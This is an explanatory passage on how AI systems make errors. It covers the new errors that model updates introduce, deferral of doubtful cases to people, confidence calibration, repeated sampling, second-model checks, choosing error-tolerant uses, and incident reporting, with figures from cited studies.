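An update that makes a system more accurate can also make its users' knowledge of it out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, describes a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned to trust it with elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may accept wrong advice about them.

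New errors appear because ordinary training rewards a model for correct answers regardless of which cases the previous version got right. Many different models can be about equally accurate, so the new one may fail on different cases. Adding categories can also cause new errors. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that more categories leave less room between neighbouring ones, so a slight shift in the boundary between two of them can turn even a confident correct answer into a wrong one.

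*Compatibility* is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

C = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

Suppose the AI from the running example, which makes 60 errors in 1,000 cases, gets an update that makes only 45:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 910 | 30 | 940 |
| **Old version wrong** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
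| **Total** | 955 | 45 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 94% to 95.5%, and compatibility is 910 / 940, or 96.8%, even though 30 of the 45 remaining errors are new to users. If all 45 were new, compatibility would still be 95.2%. For accurate systems, the number of new errors is therefore easier to interpret than the compatibility percentage.

Bansal and colleagues used the game with Marvin to test how updates affect players. Halfway through 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, the new errors were a subset of the old ones. Marvin might fail only on small blue squares, for example, instead of all blue squares. These players earned more. For other players, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. They earned less than they would have with the less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn again when it failed.

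Real data can produce large numbers of new errors. The researchers trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. The larger training sets improved performance every time, but compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. To raise it, they changed the quantity that training minimises:

L + λD

L is the usual penalty for wrong answers. D is the same penalty, but counts only the examples that the old model got right. An error on one of those examples therefore carries 1 + λ times the penalty of any other error. A moderate λ made the new models more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but raising compatibility further led to a larger loss. Training the new model to imitate the old one worked less well, partly because the new model also copied the old one's mistakes.

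#### New errors in language models

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, found the same problem in language models. They adapted Llama 1 and Llama 2 to school maths problems, and accuracy rose from 24.5% with Llama 1 to 33.1% with Llama 2. But on 8.5% of all the problems, Llama 1 was right and Llama 2 was wrong. Llama 2 therefore failed on roughly a third of the problems that Llama 1 had solved, which is a compatibility of about 65%.

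To reduce new errors after an update, Echterhoff and colleagues train the new model a little further on each task. This training keeps the model close to its updated version where it predicts the next piece of text correctly, and pulls it towards the old version where it is wrong. On a multiple-choice test of everyday language, this reduced new errors in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 by 40%, and compatibility rose from about 86% to 92%. Accuracy also rose by nearly seven points, which explains part of the reduction. The method did little for updates that had already made a model much more accurate. They also argue that wrong answers should stay consistent, because users may have learned to work around them.

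More recent models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates to open models, the latest from 2025. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 percentage points, but after every update the new model got some questions wrong that the old one had answered correctly. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. On a test of 164 programming problems, in each of the five updates between models of similar ability, the new model failed 10 to 17 problems that the old one had solved.

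Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign that would identify the broken answers. On one multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence identified them well if they knew that the old answer had been right (an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85). Without that knowledge, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because a model is also unsure about questions that both versions get wrong. No other signal worked for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, but this clearly helped in only one of the three cases they highlight. Switching back repaired some new errors but also lost some of the new model's improvements.

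All of these were small models that answered without a separate reasoning stage, so the rates may be quite different for today's leading systems. Developers can also cause such errors without replacing the whole model. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the searches that go wrong when developers replace only the component that finds documents. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits how many previously correct answers models may lose as they learn to decline unanswerable questions about pictures.

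### What familiar errors cost

In the running example, 25 of the AI's 60 errors are in cases that the person gets right. Suppose developers retrained the AI so that it still made 60 errors, but only in cases that the person also gets wrong. Nothing it did would surprise that person, but the person could not correct any of its mistakes. Choosing between their answers would give at most 94% accuracy, whereas a perfect checker could reach 96.5% with the original AI. The same problem arises if a second reader of mammograms misses exactly the cancers that the first reader misses.

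This conflict arises when the system and the person checking it make errors on the same cases, but familiar kinds of error can also fall on different cases. A careful colleague's 25 new errors would be ordinary human ones, yet the first person could still correct them. Ideally, then, an AI would make the kinds of mistake people know to look for, on cases the person checking would get right. Training on human judgements might move a model towards this, or it might lead the model to share people's blind spots. Only a case-by-case comparison would show which.

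There is also no conflict if training removes the strange errors without adding others. An AI that made only the 35 shared errors would be 96.5% accurate with nobody checking its work. The gains on ImageNet-A are at least partly of this kind, since the models got more pictures right. On skin lesions, the correction pipeline removed 75 non-human errors and added 11 human-like ones, so most of the change was a reduction in errors.

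If developers can only exchange strange errors for shared ones, the choice depends on how many strange errors a checker would catch. If c is again the cost of an unfamiliar error relative to an ordinary one, and the checker catches a share r of the 25, the errors that get through cost 25c(1 − r), while 25 shared errors cost 25. Ignoring any correct answers that the checker spoils, the exchange is worthwhile if

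r < 1 − 1/c.

At c = 1.4, roughly the ratio in Müller's experiment with railway pictures, familiar errors are better if the checker would catch fewer than about 29% of the unfamiliar ones. At c = 2, the limit is 50%. If an unfamiliar error is no worse than a familiar one (c = 1), replacing unfamiliar errors with familiar ones is never worthwhile.

Familiar errors are therefore most useful where nobody can step in, as in a driverless taxi, and where other people rely on guessing what the system will do. They are least useful where a capable person judges every case independently, as when two radiologists read the same mammogram. Making errors predictable avoids this choice. Marvin's failures on small circles were nothing like human mistakes, but a player who had noticed the pattern could correct every one.

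## What can catch the unfamiliar errors that remain?

Organisations can catch some of the strange errors that developers don't remove and users don't learn to predict. They can have the system hand doubtful cases to a person, let users question its answers, or compare several answers to the same question. These methods all need some sign that an answer may be wrong, such as low confidence or a disagreement. If a system makes the same mistake confidently every time, there may be no such sign, and the main option left is to limit the harm it can do.

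### Handing doubtful cases to a person

The usual starting point for deferral, or handing cases to a person, is Chow's rule, which the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) traces to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. If a mistake costs 1 and asking a person costs c, the system should hand over a case when

1 − p > c

where p is the probability that the system's answer is right.

Suppose a wrong loan decision costs a bank €100 and a review by an employee costs €5, so c is 0.05. If the system is 98% sure of its answer, deciding alone has an expected cost of €2, less than the cost of a review. If it is 90% sure, the expected cost is €10, so it should hand the case to an employee.

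*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that Chow's rule assumes the second decision-maker is always right. If the employee gets 10% of such cases wrong, handing one over costs €5 for the review plus an expected €10 for mistakes. The system should then keep any case it is more than 85% sure about, including the one it would have handed over before.

People are also better at some cases than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send these cases to a doctor, even if the doctor is worse at recognising them than the model. Their alternative, *learning to defer*, trains the system on a record of the person's decisions as well as the right answers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*,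 show that, if reviews are free, the fewest errors result from handing over case x when

p(x) ≤ q(x)

where p(x) is the chance that the model's best answer is right and q(x) is the chance that the person is right.

Madras and colleagues tested the idea on records of criminal defendants, with a simulated judge who had extra information but was unreliable about younger defendants. The trained system sent the judge more cases with older defendants and fewer with younger ones, and together they were more accurate than either alone. Mozannar and Sontag used small photographs and a simulated average person, based on real people's labels, who was right 95.2% of the time. The model classified 52% of the photographs itself, with 99.2% accuracy, and left the rest to the simulated person, for a combined accuracy of 96.3%. A simpler method, which estimated the model's and the person's reliability separately,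 reached 95.1%.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) reports a harder test, with real radiologists, 324 chest X-rays and 14 possible conditions. The AI was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists 91.9%, and ordinary learning to defer did no better than the AI alone. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the system could also choose to show the radiologist the AI's assessment, and it handed over 38% of cases. But a version that was given only the condition in question, and nothing about the individual X-ray, did equally well. It could learn whether the AI or the radiologist was better at each condition, but it couldn't pick out a strange error on one X-ray. The radiologists had also read different sets of X-rays, so Sun and colleagues had to merge their readings and treat them as one person's.

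Deferral can also move errors onto one group. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, a classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets as offensive more often if they were in African-American English. The gap in false flags was 23 percentage points for the classifier and 3 for a simulated person, but 45 for a system that combined them using the simpler method. The person's reliability can also change, for example when they get tired, so *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) replaces q(x) with a value that varies over time.

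### How well does confidence reveal a mistake?

These rules are only as good as their estimate of p. If a system assigns a 99% probability to a wrong answer, Chow's rule sends the case for review only if a review costs less than a hundredth as much as a mistake. At that ratio, the rule would also send for review most of the cases the system gets right.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) shows how this can happen. Models from six companies answered 41 questions about a fictional collection of financial documents, three times each. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, but 21 were wrong. A rule that sent answers below 90% confidence for review would have caught none of these errors. When Claude Fable 5 had to search the whole collection, its confidence was more informative. The same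 rule would have sent 37 of its 118 answers for review, including 14 of the 23 wrong ones.

Across the six models, 72% of wrong answers in the full collection had a confidence of 80% or more. The automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, and a provisional rescoring lowered the figure to about 50%. Even at the lower figure, treating high-confidence answers as safe would have missed many errors.

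Other studies measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones using AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At an AUC of 0.8, handing over the least confident 10% of cases in the running example would catch only about 40% of the AI's errors, assuming confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones.

Few models do better than that. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 language models on up to 1,500 exam questions each. Their AUCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.81, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Confidence was most informative in applied and professional subjects (0.75 on average) and least informative in formal reasoning and natural science (about 0.66). *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested three small models on grading students' work and found AUCs of 0.68 to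 0.86. The weakest model's confidence scores took only three values, all close to certainty, which leaves little room to choose a useful threshold.

Updates can introduce confident new errors. Google's Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of the errors its predecessor had made with high confidence. But it also got 32 questions wrong that the older model had answered correctly, and its average confidence on those was 91%. Cacioli found a better result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which reported an average confidence of 72% on its 31 new errors.

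A less accurate model can be more confident than a more accurate one. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to identify a teenager's writing, where guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 25% of the time and was 86% confident on average. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and was 67% confident on average. If people checked only the answers that fell below a confidence threshold between those two averages, they would tend to check Fable's correct answers and miss GPT-4o's wrong ones.

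A model's confidence is most useful when it matches how often the model is right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guessed among four options and always reported 25% confidence would score 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, about level with the one person tested (0.105), but five did worse than the guesser. All these models have successors, which may do better.

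Deferral is therefore best at catching low-confidence errors, and each case handed over takes a person's time. It misses confident errors, even those a person would have avoided.

### Letting users ask follow-up questions

A person who receives a doubtful case may want to investigate it. Weld and Bansal expect a single explanation to leave some questions unanswered, so they propose a system that lets users:

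- change the comparison, by asking why the model didn't choose some other answer
- ask for more detail, perhaps about one group, such as women over 50
- see the training examples that most influenced the decision
- ask for the smallest change that would alter the output
- add or remove a concept used in the explanation
- alter the input and see what happens to the output and the explanation
- correct the model, for example by fixing a wrong label in its training data

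They illustrate this with a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish. It correctly labels a picture of a clownfish among sea anemones as a fish. The user asks why, and a LIME explanation suggests that the background may have mattered more than the fish. If so, the classifier might mislabel a dog in front of an anemone as a fish.

The user then asks which training pictures most influenced the answer. These show both anemones and clownfish, so they don't settle the question. The explanation has only raised a suspicion, so the user tests it by removing the background and running the classifier again. If it still answers "fish" and the explanation now highlights the animal, the background wasn't necessary for this picture. If the answer changes, the user has found a fault before it caused an error.

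Later studies suggest that conversation improves understanding more reliably than it improves decisions. In 2023, Tong Zhang and colleagues found that discussing explanations of image classifiers with a human expert made people better at picking the most accurate of three classifiers. The same year, Dylan Slack and colleagues published TalkToModel, which answers typed questions about a model. Of the healthcare workers who tried it, 73% said they would use it over a point-and-click alternative.

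But Gaole He and colleagues found in 2025 that people who questioned an AI system through a chat interface still relied on it too much, as did people with a dashboard of explanations. The chat users understood the system better and trusted it more. Overreliance increased when a language model ran the conversation. Fluent conversation may make people think they have checked an answer when they have only heard more reasons for it.

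Dialogue can expose a strange rule when a user has a suspicion and can test it. It won't reveal a fault nobody asks about, and it takes too long to use on every case. Finding influential training examples requires access to the model and its data. Correcting an opaque model is harder still. Weld and Bansal see no general way to turn an edit of a simplified explanation into a change in the model itself.

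### Asking the same question several times

Having software repeat a question costs far less than having a person investigate it. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues had Google's PaLM model solve each school maths problem 40 times and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Today's models solve such problems much more reliably, so repetition can improve their accuracy less.

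Voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the majority of five attempts will be right 84% of the time. If it answers correctly only 30% of the time, the majority will be right 16% of the time. Repetition would not correct a model's answers to the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* that it failed on every run.

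Rewording a question can help catch errors that a model would repeat if asked the same question again. In the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma usually misdescribed a function until Claude renamed the function's inputs. A vote among the original answers would have selected the wrong description, but a system that compared answers to both versions would have detected the conflict and could have referred it to a person. In 2022, Simran Arora and colleagues tested a related method that used a model to turn each task into several differently worded questions, then combined the answers. It raised performance by about 10% on average over ordinary prompts with a few examples.

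The answers can also be used to measure confidence. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues grouped a model's repeated answers by meaning and measured how much the groups varied. This predicted errors with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a measure that ignored meaning. The method targets arbitrary errors that change from one attempt to the next, not false claims that a model repeats.

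Five attempts take roughly five times as much computing as one, and rewording may change the question. Rewording also does little to catch visual errors if every version includes the same picture. A user could crop or rotate the picture, but would have to check that the right answer stayed the same.

### Checking with a second model

A model that reviews its own answer may repeat its mistake. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave a confidence for each of four mutually exclusive answers, so the total should have been 100%. Depending on how confidence was measured, the total was roughly 135% to 243% when the answers appeared to come from the user, and 198% to 315% when they appeared to be the model's own. Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that asking GPT-4 to review its own solutions to maths problems lowered its accuracy from 95.5% to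 91.5%.

A different model avoids the bias towards its own answers, but it may still make the same errors. Sánchez measured how far the six companies' models failed on the same questions. The average correlation between two models was 0.43 under the original scoring and 0.21 under the revised one. To see what this means for a check, suppose two models are each wrong in 10% of cases, and a person decides whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

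| Correlation between errors | Both models wrong | Cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| **0 (independent)** | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| **0.21** | 2.9% | 14.2% |
| **0.43** | 4.9% | 10.3% |

The second model would expose 90% of the first model's mistakes if their errors were independent, but only about half at a correlation of 0.43. If both models are wrong but give different answers, the disagreement would also reveal some of the remaining errors. The check also sends many correct answers to a person, since one of the models is right in every case in the last column.

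The measured gains from a second model are modest. In the image experiment by Liu and colleagues, a second classifier raised accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points, and a person raised it by more. A second model may still be worthwhile because it is cheaper than a person and can check every answer. It helps least with errors that AI models share, which people might also find the strangest.

### Choosing tasks that can tolerate errors

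An organisation that can't catch every error can choose a use in which errors do less harm. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied 774 AI applications, including 261 that had caused harm, to find out when a system's likely performance falls short of what a task needs. They produced seven grids for teams to fill in before building anything. Three cover the main risks: whether the system will perform well enough to be useful, whether it will perform worse for some groups, and how often it will make serious errors. The others cover the quality of the data, important facts missing from it, how many errors users expect, and how easily users can detect and repair them.

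The same technology can suit one task and not another:

| Technology | Use that tolerates errors | Use that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Speech recognition** | Voicemail, where the listener can usually work out the meaning | Court transcripts, where exact wording matters |
| **Content filtering** | Social media with human moderators | Online lessons for children |
| **Text generation** | Exercises that Duolingo's teaching experts select and edit | Articles that Gizmodo published without human review |

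Errors that are hard to detect can also remove the benefit of using AI. A chatbot can draft a legal motion quickly, but it may invent citations. A lawyer who has to check every citation and argument may save no time.

Saxena and colleagues' most detailed example is from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's Family Screening Tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, and hotline workers use its score to decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. A high score leads to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. A false alarm can contribute to separating a family, and a missed case can leave a child in danger. A later system, Hello Baby, makes a similar prediction from similar records, but the county uses it to offer voluntary help to parents of newborns. A false alarm then leads to an offer of help the family doesn't need, and families the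 system misses can still get basic services.

This approach doesn't require anyone to imagine the error in advance. If a strange pattern in the records gives a family a high score, Hello Baby still only offers the family help. But Hello Baby doesn't replace the older tool, because hotline workers still have to decide which reports to investigate. The evidence for the grids is also limited, because Saxena and colleagues tried them on six existing systems whose results were already known and didn't test whether teams that use them cause less harm.

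### Restricting where a system operates

Some tasks become safer if people change the surroundings. Saxena and colleagues describe warehouses where fixed floor plans, set storage places and few pedestrians during working hours made robots' work more predictable. Waymo similarly stopped using freeways after its cars entered closed lanes. Such a restriction prevents every error that depends on the excluded conditions, even if nobody understands the cause.

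Restricting a system to certain conditions gives up the benefit it would have provided elsewhere and can't prevent errors within those conditions. Waymo's cars passed school buses on ordinary streets, and a company that excluded every place where a school bus might appear could offer little service.

### Reporting and recalling faults

People can still learn what to test for from errors that get past every other measure. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which Saxena and colleagues used in their study, let one organisation learn from another's failures. US law requires vehicle manufacturers to report a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. The EU's AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning of them.

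A recall can then remove a fault from every copy of a system, although the first correction may not work, as Waymo found. Releasing each update to a few vehicles first would limit the damage, but it may not expose a rare fault quickly. If Waymo had installed the faulty school-bus software on only 100 of its 3,000 or so cars, those cars would have taken about four months to receive one citation at the fleet's rate. Waiting that long would also delay any safety improvements in the update.

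Reporting works only for errors that someone notices. A collision is obvious, but if a lender's model rejects a borrower for staying too long at one address, the borrower may never learn that it made a mistake. The lender could look for such errors by having employees decide a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answers, then investigating the disagreements. At the rate in the running example, 100 such cases would contain two or three errors that only the model made, whether or not it was confident in those answers. Finding rarer errors would take a much larger sample.
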